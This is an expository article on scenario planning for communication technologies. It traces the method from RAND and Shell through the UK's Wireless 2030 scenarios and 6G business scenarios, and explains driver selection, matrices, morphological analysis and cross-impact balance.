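# Scenario planning for the societal effects of communication technologies: how scenarios are built and how well they have matched events

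## What a societal scenario is and how it differs from a forecast

Scenario planning is a way to prepare for the future by describing several possible futures instead of predicting one. *Wireless 2030*, published by the UK Government Office for Science in January 2023, describes four ways Britons might use mobile and other wireless networks in 2030. In one, Seamless Citizen, advanced networks reach the whole country and nearly everyone lives online, but people give up more personal data, use more energy and have worse mental health. In another, Slow Progress, 4G coverage has grown but people have stopped adopting new technology, and those who opt out of digital life cannot access key services.

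Each of the four is a scenario, a consistent description of one possible future and of how the present could lead to it. Together they make a scenario set, and its horizon, the future year they describe, is 2030. Drivers are the factors that shape how the future turns out, and here they include the quality of digital services, public trust in technology and people's attitudes to the use of their data. The analysts produced the four scenarios by crossing two uncertainties, the level of innovation and attitudes to connectivity. The scenarios are societal because they describe how people and institutions live with the network as well as the network itself.

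Scholars have complained for decades that nobody agrees on what a scenario is. Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, tested the complaint by collecting more than 400 full and partial definitions, and found that they mostly overlap. The shared definition is a possible and plausible story about outside forces in the future, which belongs to a set of real alternatives. This agreement may be slightly overstated, since most of the definitions come from the tradition that grew up around the oil company Shell. The requirement of a set is still useful, because a lone scenario is hard to tell from a prediction.

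A forecast is a statement of what will happen, or of how likely it is, and events can prove it right or wrong. For example, the trade site Fierce Wireless reported in *Ofcom* that William Webb, head of research and development at Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, expected no new or different wireless technology for 20 years, only new uses of existing kinds. This forecast can be checked, but only after deciding whether a new mobile generation such as 5G counts as new technology or as an improvement of the old.

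In their four futures, by contrast, the UK government analysts put 2030 data demand for connected and autonomous vehicles at 0.25 terabits per second in Slow Progress and 41 in Seamless Citizen, more than 160 times as much. A forecaster would have to choose one figure or attach a probability to each, but scenario planners usually do neither. According to *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), they conventionally call a future "plausible" if it can happen, without claiming that it is likely, and treat all members of a set as equally plausible. This convention underlies the common defence, which appears in a Harvard Business Review (2013) article on Shell, that such scenarios were never really about predicting.

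### Three questions about the future

Some researchers use the word "scenario" more loosely. *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) sorts scenarios by whether the user wants to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a given target.

Predictive scenarios describe what will happen, usually under stated conditions. Analysys Mason's *5G wireless infrastructure deployment scenarios over the next decade* calculates what further 5G roll-out in the UK would cost under several assumptions about how the market might develop. This is close to ordinary forecasting with the inputs varied. Börjeson and colleagues count such work as a scenario because many practitioners do, though they acknowledge that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, who popularised scenarios in the 1960s, would have refused to.

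Exploratory scenarios describe what can happen, as the four futures for 2030 do. Normative scenarios describe a desired future and how to reach it. The same British exercise also includes a normative method, which it calls backcasting. Officials first complete a sentence such as "In 2030, we will be…", then work out what that ambition requires in policy, money and public dialogue, and finally decide what they must achieve by 2028, by 2025, by next year and within six months.

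The kind of scenario matters when someone later compares it with events. If a desired future doesn't happen, the scenario's makers may have described the path to it badly, or a government may have chosen not to follow that path.

### From RAND to Shell

The formal use of scenarios began in the late 1950s, when researchers at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the US military, described the conditions in which a weapon or strategy would have to work. Kahn, a physicist and nuclear strategist at RAND, took the word from theatre and film. According to Spaniol and Rowland, the humorist Leo Rosten suggested it because Hollywood's newer term, "screenplay", did not sound dignified enough, and Kahn liked that it emphasized making a story over forecasting. Kahn and Wiener later defined a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events constructed to draw attention to causes and decision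 points.

Kahn left RAND in 1961 and founded the Hudson Institute, which sold these methods to companies, with Shell as an early client. *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'* (Turnbull, 2022), a history based on Shell and British government archives, traces Kahn's influence on Pierre Wack, a planner at Shell's French company who met Kahn in 1965. At the time, Shell used a forecasting system that looked six years ahead and assumed the oil business would keep growing as before.

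Shell's scenario planning became famous through Wack's own account of it, *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985). He argued that forecasts are dangerous because they are often right. They hold while conditions stay much the same, then fail at the big shifts, when a company needs them most. He cited US output in 1982, which fell 1.8% after the median of five prominent forecasters in mid-1981 had predicted 2.1% growth.

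Wack's group in London presented four scenarios in 1971, one of them a "surprise-free" continuation of the old plan. Shell's executives found them sensible but did not know how to use them. So the planners went through the oil-producing countries one by one and asked how much oil each had and how much income each could usefully spend. No country had both plenty of oil and plenty of use for the income. Those with the largest reserves therefore had good reason to pump less than the demand forecasts required and let the price rise.

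In September 1972 the group presented two families of scenarios built on that finding. In the A family, a supply disruption came in 1975, when producers and companies were due to renegotiate their price agreement, and the scenarios differed in how governments and markets responded. In the B family, enough oil kept flowing. The planners wrote the B scenarios largely to discredit them. One required what they called three miracles: huge discoveries in every oil region at once, producers happy to run down their reserves for money they could not spend, and no war or accident that called for spare capacity. By 1973 they had dropped the B family and told managers that the disruption was certain, although they did not know when it would come, how far prices would rise or how the players would react.

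The embargo came in October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, two years earlier than Shell's planners had expected. They had understood why producers would restrict supply, but their scenario did not include the war, though Wack's 1973 briefing did list political "accidents" among the things an oil company should expect. This record only partly supports the claim in Shell (2013), a booklet for the fortieth anniversary of the company's scenarios, that its decision makers were "mentally prepared for the worst" because they had already imagined it.

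The scenarios were further off on price. Michael Jefferson joined Shell as chief economist in January 1974 and later went back to the original scenario books. Jefferson (2022), in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, found that the highest price in the January 1973 book was $6.15 a barrel, in a scenario called "Energy Crisis". Oil prices then roughly quadrupled. Jefferson had privately given Shell's chairman a guess of $10 to $12, and he regards the actual rise as in line with it. He also thinks the planners understated the damage to growth and inflation. He is a former colleague with his own forecast to defend, but the $6.15 figure comes from the book itself.

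Accounts differ on how much the scenarios changed what Shell did. Wack estimated that no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres acted on the 1972 set before the crisis. The historian Bretton Fosbrook, as reported by Turnbull, doubts that the scenarios much affected operations and thinks business schools created the legend. Turnbull concludes from Wack's papers that they did influence the company, and that Shell used them to press the British government towards energy conservation, though other oil companies were giving governments similar warnings. The legend leaves out the clearest early effect on Shell's investments. According to Jefferson, the 1971 scenarios encouraged a move into coal and nuclear power, including a costly half-share in a reactor business that Shell took in 1973 and gave up in 1981.

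I think Wack's account only partly supports the usual lesson that Shell did well because it had stopped predicting.

By 1973 his team was mainly forecasting that a disruption would certainly come, and it built scenarios around that forecast to cover what the planners did not know.

Two other schools developed in the same years. In France, Gaston Berger and later Michel Godet developed La Prospective, which starts from the future a society prefers and uses it to guide policy, so its scenarios are largely normative. At RAND, Ted Gordon and Olaf Helmer continued to use probabilities. In their approach, called probabilistic modified trends, analysts extend a past trend, ask experts how likely various events that would change it are, and adjust the curve accordingly. The result is much closer to a forecast than Wack's stories are. The Shell tradition became the most popular of the three, and most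 societal scenarios about networks borrow from it.

### Usage scenarios

Telecom engineers use "scenario" in a different sense. In mobile network standards, a "usage scenario" is a class of service that the network must be able to support. IMT-2030, the International Telecommunication Union's framework for 6G, the mobile generation planned for about 2030, has six. According to *Industrial Viewpoints on RAN Technologies for 6G* (Shafi, Larsson and colleagues, 2026), three grew out of 5G: immersive communication (such as rich interactive video), massive communication (very large numbers of sensors and devices) and hyper-reliable, low-latency communication. The other three are ubiquitous connectivity, AI and communication, and integrated sensing and communication, in which the radio network also detects objects and their movements.

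Engineers then set targets for these classes. For 6G they include a peak download rate of 36 gigabits per second, up from 20 for 5G, and a million connected devices per square kilometre, the same as for 5G. Such a list doesn't cover who will own the sensors, who will trust them or who will go without. One network also has to serve all six classes at once, whereas at most one of the four British futures for 2030 can come true.

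Usage scenarios contain an implicit forecast that customers will want the service. 5G had three usage scenarios, and demand for them has been uneven. Shafi and colleagues, several of whom work for equipment makers and operators, write that most 5G services are still mobile broadband and fixed wireless access, and that industry has adopted the ultra-reliable, low-latency class less than expected.

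The double meaning of "scenario" complicates literature searches. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Scenarios in Computing Research*, searched a decade of computing papers for studies that use scenarios to explore the future of new technologies. Of the 436 abstracts they rejected, 183 used the word in another sense, often to mean a fixed set of conditions for testing a self-driving car.

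### Who asks for societal scenarios, and why

Ministries want to know whether a policy would work in more than one future. The UK's digital ministry commissioned the 2030 scenarios while it was writing a strategy for wireless infrastructure, and the UK government analysts proposed that officials test an existing plan against each future to see whether it would fail and why. They also concluded that building networks might not be enough, because the infrastructure could be underused without public support and willing service providers. The National Infrastructure Commission, which advises the government on long-term investment, had a narrower need and asked Analysys Mason for cost estimates.

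Government scenario work, unlike Shell's, often has no single client, because many departments and outside groups have a stake in the answer. Robert Lempert and colleagues describe this difficulty in the European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), a review of 52 studies. They found little compelling evidence for the large benefits that promoters of scenarios often advertise. The one study they found that measured company performance linked scenario use to higher profits in two British industries, water supply and IT consulting. That is a correlation, and profitable firms may just have more time for planning.

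The companies that typically use scenarios are large firms in capital-intensive industries that plan more than ten years ahead. Network operators fit this description well, since a new mobile generation arrives about once a decade and they must invest long before customers sign up. At Shell, for example, Wack's team wrote two "phantom" scenarios in which the oil disruption arrived 5 or 15 years late, roughly the time needed to bring a new plant into service and to pay it off, respectively. Managers could then measure how much they would regret having prepared for a crisis that did not come when expected. An operator could do the same for a 6G network that customers are slow to adopt.

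Equipment makers and internet bodies have also commissioned scenarios. Around 2010, both Cisco and the Internet Society published scenarios of the internet's future. Cisco makes routers, so it has an interest in how large the market will grow. The Internet Society is a non-profit organisation that works to keep the internet open.

University researchers mostly use scenarios for other purposes. Barnett and colleagues identified five aims in the 59 papers they included: to learn what the people affected need and value, to let marginalised groups imagine technologies for themselves, to provoke ethical reflection, to anticipate threats, and to explore how people see a technology before its launch. The number of papers rose from an average of two a year in 2015–2020 to 15 in 2024, and 21 of the 59 deal mainly with AI. A planner at Shell wrote for a few dozen executives who had to decide where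 to invest the company's money, whereas many of these researchers write for, or with, people who don't make such decisions but will live with the results.

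## Collecting the drivers of change and choosing the decisive ones

Before planners can build scenarios, they have to identify what could change the thing they care about, and which of those changes are both important and hard to predict. The order of work is fairly standard. The United Nations Development Programme's *Foresight for Strategic Planning Toolkit* (2026), for example, has planners map the subject, scan for signs of change, identify drivers and then prioritise them.

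The British Wireless 2030 project followed much the same order. Its analysts published their full list of drivers, so outsiders can see which ones they kept. They collected 63 drivers, judged 26 to be the most critical and uncertain, sorted those into five groups, and ended with four scenarios.

### Fixing the question, place and horizon

The wording of the question affects which drivers people look for. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), the Government Office for Science's manual for officials, gives the example of a team that could ask about the future of the car, of transport or of mobility. A team that asks only about the car will probably overlook people switching to other ways of getting around.

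Wireless 2030 examined how UK demand for wireless connectivity would develop and how it might shape public services by 2030. It covered six areas (culture, education, environment, healthcare, security and transport) and every kind of wireless network from 4G and Wi-Fi to satellites. It left out the back-office computing of public bodies.

The client usually sets the place, but the time horizon is harder to choose. RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, advises against a date so near that the uncertainties hardly matter or so far off that the scenarios become speculative. It suggests about 25 years for public health, where ageing matters a great deal, and more than 50 for climate, but warns that even ten years can be difficult for technology. Wireless 2030 took its horizon from the wireless strategy that the digital ministry was writing, so it looked only seven years past its publication.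 *Mobile Wireless Business World in the 6G Era* (Ikezumi, 2021), a master's thesis on the mobile industry, uses 2035 because a new mobile generation needs several years after its launch to reach most users.

RIVM ranks the drivers before it sets the place and time horizon. This order seems wrong, because both ratings depend on the horizon. Ageing, for example, barely changes a country in two years but can change it a lot in 25.

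Planners also have to separate drivers from their own decisions. The UK government analysts left future UK wireless policy out of their scenarios because officials would use the scenarios to test that policy. This is sensible, but a large enough policy can also change the conditions the scenarios describe. *Demand for wireless connectivity* (Government Office for Science, 2023) reports that a few months later the government set a goal of bringing standalone 5G, which does not rely on 4G equipment, to all populated areas by 2030. Two of the four scenarios describe a country that still depends mainly on 4G in 2030, which would be hard to reconcile with the government meeting that goal.

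### Scanning for drivers

Horizon scanning is a systematic search for trends and early signs of change. The Government Office for Science recommends that about ten people each write one page a week on something they have found, how it relates to the question and why it might matter. After six weeks they have 60 pages. They look at other organisations' scans, professional journals, foreign newspapers and social media, and are supposed to include ideas that seem irrelevant at first.

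Most teams sort the drivers they find under six headings: political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental (PESTLE). The headings help them check for gaps. Some teams use STEEPV, which adds values and omits law. RIVM prefers a version that begins with demographics, and recommends dealing with values separately.

The Wireless 2030 analysts combined material from across government, desk research and expert interviews. The interview count is 15 in the main report and 20 in the annexes. The table shows the long list of drivers beside the 26 that the analysts kept.

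| Heading | Found | Kept | Example kept | Example dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 9 | 6 | Trust in government | Internet access as a human right |
| Economic | 11 | 5 | Gap in digital skills | Falling cost of connected devices |
| Social | 13 | 6 | Digital divide between generations | Work that no longer needs a fixed place |
| Technological | 15 | 4 | Fragmentation of the connectivity market | Virtual and augmented reality |
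| Legislative | 5 | 3 | Volume and variety of cybercrime | Law lagging behind technology |
| Environmental | 10 | 2 | Energy demands of networks and data | More frequent extreme weather |

How a team words a driver can affect its rating. The Government Office for Science advises using a short phrase that includes the direction of change, such as "Sustained economic growth in China" instead of "The Economy". This is clearer but may make the direction look settled. For example, "Decreasing cost of connected devices" specifies an outcome that a phrase like "Levels of trust in government" would leave open. The UK government's main report and its annexes describe some drivers differently. In the annexes, any asset "can be" turned into a digital token for trade online, but in the main report, where the same driver counts as a critical uncertainty, this is only a possibility.

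The team then merges duplicates so that each idea counts once. This can be difficult. Ikezumi's list of 64 drivers includes the sharing economy under both economic and cultural headings, data privacy under social and cultural, and the UN's development goals under social and environmental. In Wireless 2030, "Industry 4.0" (highly connected and automated manufacturing) still appeared twice, once for its productivity gains and once for its spread.

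Splitting an idea into several drivers can also weaken it. The British long list split the digital divide into three drivers: generation, place and income. The analysts dropped the income driver, although by their own evidence one in five households struggled to afford telecoms services in 2020. Money was still the main dividing line in one of the finished scenarios, Us and Them, where good connectivity belongs to people who can pay for it.

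### Rating impact and uncertainty

The raters place each driver on a grid, with importance on one axis and uncertainty on the other. Drivers that are both important and uncertain are the critical uncertainties, and these are used to build the scenarios. Organisations should act now on drivers that are important and fairly certain, monitor those that are uncertain but less important, and set the rest aside.

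The important, predictable drivers become background that all the scenarios share. Ikezumi wrote this background out as a separate text before her four stories. In it, 6G launches in 2029, and by 2035 half of the world's vehicles drive themselves and holograms are widely available on mobile devices. These are bold forecasts, but because all four scenarios assume them, comparing the scenarios won't show a reader any doubt about them. Raters therefore do more damage when they wrongly treat a driver as predictable than when they wrongly treat one as uncertain.

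"Uncertain" is also easy to confuse with "unlikely". A yes-or-no event is most uncertain when its chance is near 50%. The British analysts cited an estimate of 1.6% to 2% for the chance of an extreme solar storm within a decade, so a planner can be fairly confident that no such storm will come in that time. Ikezumi nonetheless rated uncertainty by asking how probable each driver was, and RIVM also uses "likelihood" as another name for uncertainty.

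RIVM's fuller account of uncertainty is more useful because it includes both how predictable a development is and how far experts agree about it. The two don't always go together, since experts may all agree that something can't be predicted, or may confidently contradict one another. RIVM separates both from what it calls normative uncertainty, or disagreement about what kind of future is desirable. At least one of the 26 British drivers, "polarising views on data sovereignty", seems to be largely of this kind.

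For Wireless 2030, more than 40 people from industry, universities and government rated the drivers in a workshop. The annexes give evidence for every driver but no scores, so readers can't tell whether the participants dropped remote work, for example, because they thought it unimportant or because they thought its future was settled.

#### Workshop voting

A workshop is the quickest way to rate drivers. The Government Office for Science's *Driver Mapping* (2024), a worksheet for facilitators, describes an exercise that takes less than two and a half hours. Groups of four to ten people write drivers on sticky notes, then spend 30 to 40 minutes placing them on the grid. Each group marks the three to five most important drivers with coloured dots, and the groups then compare grids.

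People in a workshop hear one another's reasons, which can correct mistakes, but they also hear what the most senior or most talkative person thinks before they have made up their own minds. Time is also short, since a group that had to place all 63 of the British drivers in 40 minutes would have less than 40 seconds for each.

#### Interviews

British officials often use Seven Questions, a set of interview questions that Shell pioneered. The interviewer asks what the person would want to know from a time traveller who had seen the outcome, what a good and a bad outcome would look like, what the organisation would have to change, what it can learn from its past, which decisions it must make soon, and what the person would do with no constraints. Interviews last about an hour, and interviewers may quote people only anonymously. Most of the strategic issues come up in the first 12 to 15 interviews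 inside an organisation.

Interviews produce reasons rather than scores, so someone has to turn the conversations into ratings. Ikezumi gave the highest priority to drivers that appeared in both her interviews and her scanning, then to those from interviews alone, and finally to those from scanning alone. The rule is simple and others could repeat it, but it favours whatever the interviewees already had in mind.

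#### The Delphi method

The Delphi method collects the views of an expert panel through repeated anonymous questionnaires, so nobody has to contradict a superior in public. The Government Office for Science recommends 12 to 16 experts and three rounds over three to six months.

In round one, each expert suggests about ten issues, so a panel of 15 produces around 150, and the organisers group the similar ones. In round two, each expert picks the ten most important from the combined list, without ranking them, and the organisers count how often each issue is picked. In round three, the experts score each of roughly the top 40% of issues out of ten for importance, and the organisers average the scores. Other versions of Delphi also show experts the group's answers and invite them to revise their own.

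The organisers can add a second column to round three, for example to score urgency. To place drivers on the grid, they would need a column for uncertainty, because a panel that scores only importance cannot separate a critical uncertainty from a predictable trend.

A Delphi panel can also lose good ideas early. Suppose 50 issues remain after grouping, and the top 20 go on to round three. If only two experts know enough to see why an issue matters, it will probably finish below 20th and never get a score. The Government Office for Science warns organisers not to report only the highest-scoring issues, since the others may point to future controversy, but following this advice can't recover an issue that was dropped before scoring. Larger panels lower the risk of a narrow range of views. The UK's Food Standards Agency invited 300 people to a Delphi exercise on changes in the food system over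 ten years.

### How the cut-off changes the result

Whatever method the raters use, someone must decide how high a driver must score to count as decisive. Suppose a panel rates six drivers from 1 to 10 for a city planning its public wireless services for 2035, with both drivers and scores invented for this example. The last three columns show the results of applying three reasonable rules to the same ratings.

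| Driver | Impact | Uncertainty | Both at least 7 | Both at least 6 | Three highest products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in how services use personal data | 8 | 8 | Kept | Kept | Kept (64) |
| Rules for sharing radio spectrum | 7 | 7 | Kept | Kept | Dropped (49) |
| Cost of network equipment | 9 | 6 | Dropped | Kept | Kept (54) |
| Willingness to use public services online | 6 | 9 | Dropped | Kept | Kept (54) |
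| Ageing population | 9 | 2 | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped (18) |
| Number of devices per person | 6 | 3 | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped (18) |

Trust is kept under every selection method, and ageing always becomes background. Which of the other drivers are chosen depends on the method, and so do the problems officials would prepare for. If both scores must reach 7, the city's scenarios will be about trust and spectrum rules. If the city multiplies the two scores and keeps the top three, spectrum rules drop out, and the scenarios will be about trust and either costs or people's willingness to go online.

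A single rater can also change whether a driver passes. If 11 of 12 people give spectrum regulation a 7 for impact and one gives it a 6, the average falls from 7 to 6.9 and the driver fails the strictest rule.

In Wireless 2030, participants put 26 of 63 drivers (41%) in the important and uncertain corner of the grid. An even spread over the four corners would have put about 16 there. Some excess is natural, since people collect drivers they expect to matter. But a stricter cutoff could easily have removed ten drivers and perhaps changed the groups the analysts formed from them. Planners can quickly test how much the cutoff matters by applying a second rule to the same scores and checking whether it selects the same drivers.

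### Five critical uncertainties and four scenarios

The British analysts sorted their 26 drivers into five groups. They used "critical uncertainties" for the groups as well as for the single drivers.

The governance agenda is about who decides how networks and digital services work. It includes the ownership of infrastructure, the regulation of radio spectrum, and the possibility that countries' internet rules will diverge. Public perception is about how much people use digital systems and trust their providers. It covers trust in government, tracking and surveillance, cybercrime, and the divide between generations.

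Network design covers how open, spread out and resilient the network is. Its drivers include the gap between town and country and the conflict between net neutrality, the rule that operators treat all traffic equally, and "slicing", which divides one network into several with different qualities of service. Sustainability and resources covers energy, minerals, skilled workers and the UK's ability to turn research into products. Stores of value covers how people and companies will make and exchange value through wireless technology, for example through tiny payments to citizens for their data.

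Five uncertainties with two outcomes each would give 32 combinations, too many to write up. The analysts looked at how the five affected one another, eliminated the less interesting pairings and settled on two broad axes. One is the level of technological innovation, which combines network design, sustainability and resources, and the skills of institutions. The other is attitudes to connectivity, which combines public perception, stores of value and the attitudes of institutions. They had to split the governance agenda between the two axes.

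Slow Progress combines slow innovation with patchy enthusiasm, and Seamless Citizen combines fast innovation with wide enthusiasm. In Unmet Promises, people want advanced services but British companies and networks fail to deliver them. In Us and Them, the technology advances, but private companies set the agenda and serve people who have money and digital skills.

A steering group of seven officials and scientific advisers, three of them from the National Cyber Security Centre, oversaw the project. The analysts also thanked about 70 other people from ministries, the police, the health service, universities, network operators such as Vodafone and BT, Google, Microsoft and several trade associations. Participants in a second workshop challenged the draft scenarios and added detail. None of the people thanked came from a consumer, patient or disability organisation, although seven of the 26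 drivers concerned public perception, more than in any other group. Nor did any of them obviously represent the people who opt out of digital life in the Slow Progress scenario.

### Where the step breaks

#### Participants from one industry

Ikezumi interviewed eight experts. Seven worked for Nokia, Huawei, Samsung, Orange or Telefónica, and the eighth was an editor for the 6G Symposium, an industry event. She chose insiders because she was studying what would happen to the established companies. The experts agreed on all the main points, including that new competitors would inevitably enter the market and that these were most likely to be large IT companies.

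Ikezumi took agreement among several experts as a sign of low uncertainty, and most of her drivers ended up on the predictable side of the grid. With such a panel, the grid may reflect how similar the experts are more than how predictable the future is. She acknowledges that it was hard to get beyond the common sense of the industry, and that rating the drivers alone, when a team would have been better, may have made her results less objective.

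Ikezumi used the grid to help choose her two axes, but neither is on her list of drivers. The first was whether the established companies change how they do business, and the second was whether they rise or fall. The second axis is the outcome she set out to explore, so it cannot also be a driver of that outcome.

#### Drivers that depend on one another

A grid treats each driver as independent of the others. But RIVM points out that economic growth, for example, may come with more immigration, which changes the labour market and people's habits. It suggests cross-impact analysis, in which experts judge how each driver affects every other and record their answers in a table.

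Wireless 2030 has dependencies of this kind. The analysts wrote that people with low trust in government are less likely to join programmes that teach digital skills. Trust belongs to the attitudes axis and the skills gap to the innovation axis, so a change on one axis should affect the other. In the Seamless Citizen scenario, public demand helps bring about the advanced network. If demand and innovation tend to rise together, the two mixed scenarios, Unmet Promises and Us and Them, would occur only for some particular reason. The analysts gave such reasons, including difficulties in bringing inventions to market, but the grid could not have shown that these were needed.

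#### Technology crowding out culture

People who work on networks find it easy to list technologies. Ikezumi's list has 21 technological drivers and 8 cultural ones, with separate entries for augmented reality, virtual reality and holograms. If raters then choose from such a list, technology has many more chances of being picked.

The British participants avoided this at the rating stage. They had listed more drivers under technology than under any other heading, but only 4 of those 15 were kept, compared with 6 of the 9 political ones. The Government Office for Science advises scanners to count their findings under each heading so that they notice an excess early. Counting helps only if the drivers are filed under the right headings. The British analysts filed "quality of human-machine interface" and "more time spent in cyberspace" as social drivers, though both are at least partly about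 technology.

#### Drivers that nobody names

Rating the drivers cannot reveal one that is missing from the list. War, for example, was missing from Shell's oil scenarios. The British list of 63 drivers has none for AI itself, though the report came out six weeks after ChatGPT's release.

The British analysts listed eight "disruptors" separately, among them new pandemic waves, power cuts, a solar storm and a mass withdrawal from online identities. They suggested that officials add each shock to each scenario and ask what would happen. This keeps in view unlikely but serious events that a scenario grid would drop, but someone still has to think of the event first. Asking different people is a more direct remedy. The Government Office for Science advises interviewing people on different sides of current debates and scanning sources in other languages.

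## Combining drivers into a set of different futures

Once planners have picked the decisive drivers, they must decide which outcomes to combine in each scenario. Most cross two critical uncertainties to make a scenario matrix, a grid with one scenario in each of its four cells. Other methods examine many more combinations and use explicit rules to decide which to keep.

### The scenario matrix

In early 2020 the 6G Flagship, a Finnish research programme at the University of Oulu, used matrices to describe the business of 6G in 2030–2035. According to Yrjölä, Ahokangas and Matinmikko-Blue (2020), in *White Paper on Business of 6G*, the participants came from research, standards work, government, telecoms and other industries. Working by teleconference and at home over four months, they collected 146 drivers and kept 23.

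Some of the 23 were trends that all the scenarios share, such as urbanisation, private networks and the need for cybersecurity. The rest were critical uncertainties, which the group identified partly by how much the participants' rankings differed. The group listed "artificial intelligence rights" as a trend, even though it described two opposite outcomes, one in which AI helps to fulfil human rights and one in which people use it to deny them.

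To build each matrix, the group chose two uncertainties it considered unrelated, gave each two opposite ends and crossed them. One matrix is about who will earn money from 6G. Its first axis is whether companies deliver services through a closed supply chain or an open ecosystem, in which many firms combine their products. Its second axis is whether existing mobile operators or new digital companies win the customers.

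| | Closed supply chain | Open ecosystem |
|---|---|---|
| Existing operators win the customers | **MNO6.0.** Operators serve both households and businesses and control the whole chain, from network to customer. | **Telco Broker.** Operators keep their customers but earn money from data, on a platform where smaller firms offer specialised services. |
| New companies win the customers | **Over-the-top.** Internet companies use their customer data to win people over and offer free or subsidised connections. Operators run the networks and sell capacity wholesale. | **Edge.** Newcomers take over both customers and networks. Communities and universities run small local networks, and operators sell wholesale connections. |

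In the Edge cell, a village with poor coverage could run its own network. In the MNO6.0 cell, Yrjölä and colleagues sketch a strategy in which operators get new radio spectrum quickly, preferably without any obligation to cover such villages.

The group made two more matrices in the same way. The user experience matrix crosses whether services are standardised or customised with whether data and other resources are controlled by users or by companies and society. The sustainability matrix crosses whether the economy is redesigned or stagnates with whether power is centralised or spread over many countries, cities and companies. The three matrices together gave 12 scenarios.

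*Sustainability as a Challenge and Driver for Novel Ecosystemic 6G Business Scenarios* (Yrjölä, Ahokangas and Matinmikko-Blue, 2020) later added a fourth theme, geopolitics, from a separate series of workshops at Oulu. The axes for this theme are democracy or authoritarianism, and China as a superpower or in retreat. This brought the total to 16 scenarios, though two of the geopolitical ones, European Haven and World of Blocks, share a single story. The article also gives the number of original drivers as 153 instead of 146 and doesn't explain the difference. Sixteen scenarios are a lot to use, and *Moving from 5G in Verticals to Sustainable 6G* (Matinmikko-Blue, Yrjölä and Ahokangas) presents four in its summary of the work.

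### How the participants rated the 6G scenarios

At the end of the workshops, the participants judged which futures were likely, a step many scenario planners avoid. They rated probability by comparing each scenario with the drivers behind it, plausibility by asking whether the story was coherent, and preferability by their own values. The published results give these judgments in words, without scores.

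| Theme | Most probable and plausible | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Business | Over-the-top and MNO6.0 | Edge |
| Sustainability | Multi-local (stagnating economy, dispersed power) | Gaia (redesigned economy, dispersed power) |
| User experience | None named | Customer6.0 (customised services, control by users) |

The participants gave similar answers on probability and plausibility, so they may not have distinguished between the two. If so, a coherent story about an unlikely future would have scored badly on both. They considered only a few of the preferred scenarios probable or plausible. Preferences also depend on who is asked, and of the 12 people listed as editors and contributors, seven worked at Oulu and none at a mobile operator.

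In the business ratings, the two most probable scenarios are both in the closed column, so the participants seem to have thought that a closed supply chain was more likely than an open ecosystem. That would make this axis less uncertain than a critical uncertainty should be. The participants were more evenly divided about who would win the customers.

### What four cells leave out

Each uncertainty with two outcomes doubles the number of possible combinations, so *n* of them give 2ⁿ. Wireless 2030 used five uncertainties, which gave 32 combinations. Using all 26 of its critical drivers would have given about 67 million. A two-by-two matrix always shows four combinations because it uses only two uncertainties.

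Planners get from many uncertainties to two axes by dropping some or merging them. *N-factorial scenarios*, a paper on scenario design, criticizes even sophisticated designs for often reducing the future to two key factors. The UK government analysts merged their five groups of drivers, which keeps them all but assumes that everything on an axis moves together. Their innovation axis, for example, includes both the design of the network and the supply of skilled workers, so a country with an excellent network but too few engineers to maintain it would belong at both ends.

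Planners can also use more axes. Cisco used three, which gives eight combinations, while the Internet Society used two. The Oulu group kept six uncertainties (eight with geopolitics) but combined them only in pairs, with one two-by-two matrix per theme. Yrjölä and colleagues describe the themes as parallel, meaning that a scenario from one can coexist with a scenario from another. A complete future would therefore combine one scenario from each matrix, which gives 64 combinations for the first three themes and 256 for all four.

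The later article partly fills this gap by sorting the scenarios into four groups, according to the kind of business model they favour. Leaving out geopolitics, the groups are:

| Business | User experience | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|
| Edge | Customer6.0 | Gaia |
| Over-the-top | Communities | The Race |
| MNO6.0 | Smart Society | Dystopia |
| Telco Broker | I Robot | Multi-local |

In these groups, open ecosystems always come with control by users and dispersed power, and closed supply chains always come with control by companies or society and centralised power. The other three uncertainties also move together, which reduces six uncertainties to two and 64 combinations to four. The article gives no evidence that the uncertainties in each group would move together.

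The participants' own ratings are evidence against this. They thought closed supply chains most probable in business, but dispersed power most probable in world politics. None of the four groups contains both, so nobody described the future that combines these two judgements.

### Listing every combination and removing contradictions

In morphological analysis, analysts list every driver and its possible outcomes, generate every combination, and remove those that contain a contradiction. They save a lot of work by checking pairs of outcomes instead of whole combinations. For example, ten drivers with two possible outcomes each produce 1,024 combinations but only 180 pairs to check.

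Suppose a planner has three drivers of a future 6G network: public trust in how services use data (high or low), coverage (national or cities only) and data rules (strict or loose). These give eight combinations. The planner may decide that low trust contradicts national coverage, because operators won't build masts for people who refuse to use the services. This removes two of the eight. When each driver has two possible values, each contradictory pair removes a quarter of the full list, so a few confident judgements can shrink it quickly.

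The method tests only whether two outcomes can occur together, not whether the combination would last. High trust and loose data rules don't contradict each other, for example, but loose rules may erode trust until it is no longer high.

### Cross-impact balance

Cross-impact balance, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle published in 2006, is a method for finding combinations of outcomes that support one another. ZIRIUS, the University of Stuttgart group that developed the method, recommends it in *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab* for subjects that people understand only in words but that are too complex to work out in their heads. Most applications are in energy, climate and sustainability. The city of Stuttgart, for example, used it to prepare for becoming climate-neutral by 2050.

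Experts score how strongly each outcome of one driver promotes or hinders each outcome of another, usually from –3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes). To test a combination of one outcome per driver, analysts add up the scores that each possible outcome receives from the outcomes chosen for the other drivers. The combination is consistent if the outcome chosen for every driver has the highest sum among that driver's possible outcomes.

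The table below gives scores for the three network drivers. All of the scores are invented.

| If this is so… | …the push towards high trust is | …towards national coverage is | …towards strict rules is |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | – | +2 | –1 |
| Low trust | – | –2 | +1 |
| National coverage | +1 | – | +2 |
| Cities only | –1 | – | –2 |
| Strict rules | +2 | –1 | – |
| Loose rules | –2 | +1 | – |

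The reasoning behind the scores is that people who trust digital services use them more, which makes rural masts profitable. Strict rules protect trust but reduce what operators earn from data. Once a network reaches everyone, parliament takes more interest in regulating it, and distrust adds to the pressure for regulation.

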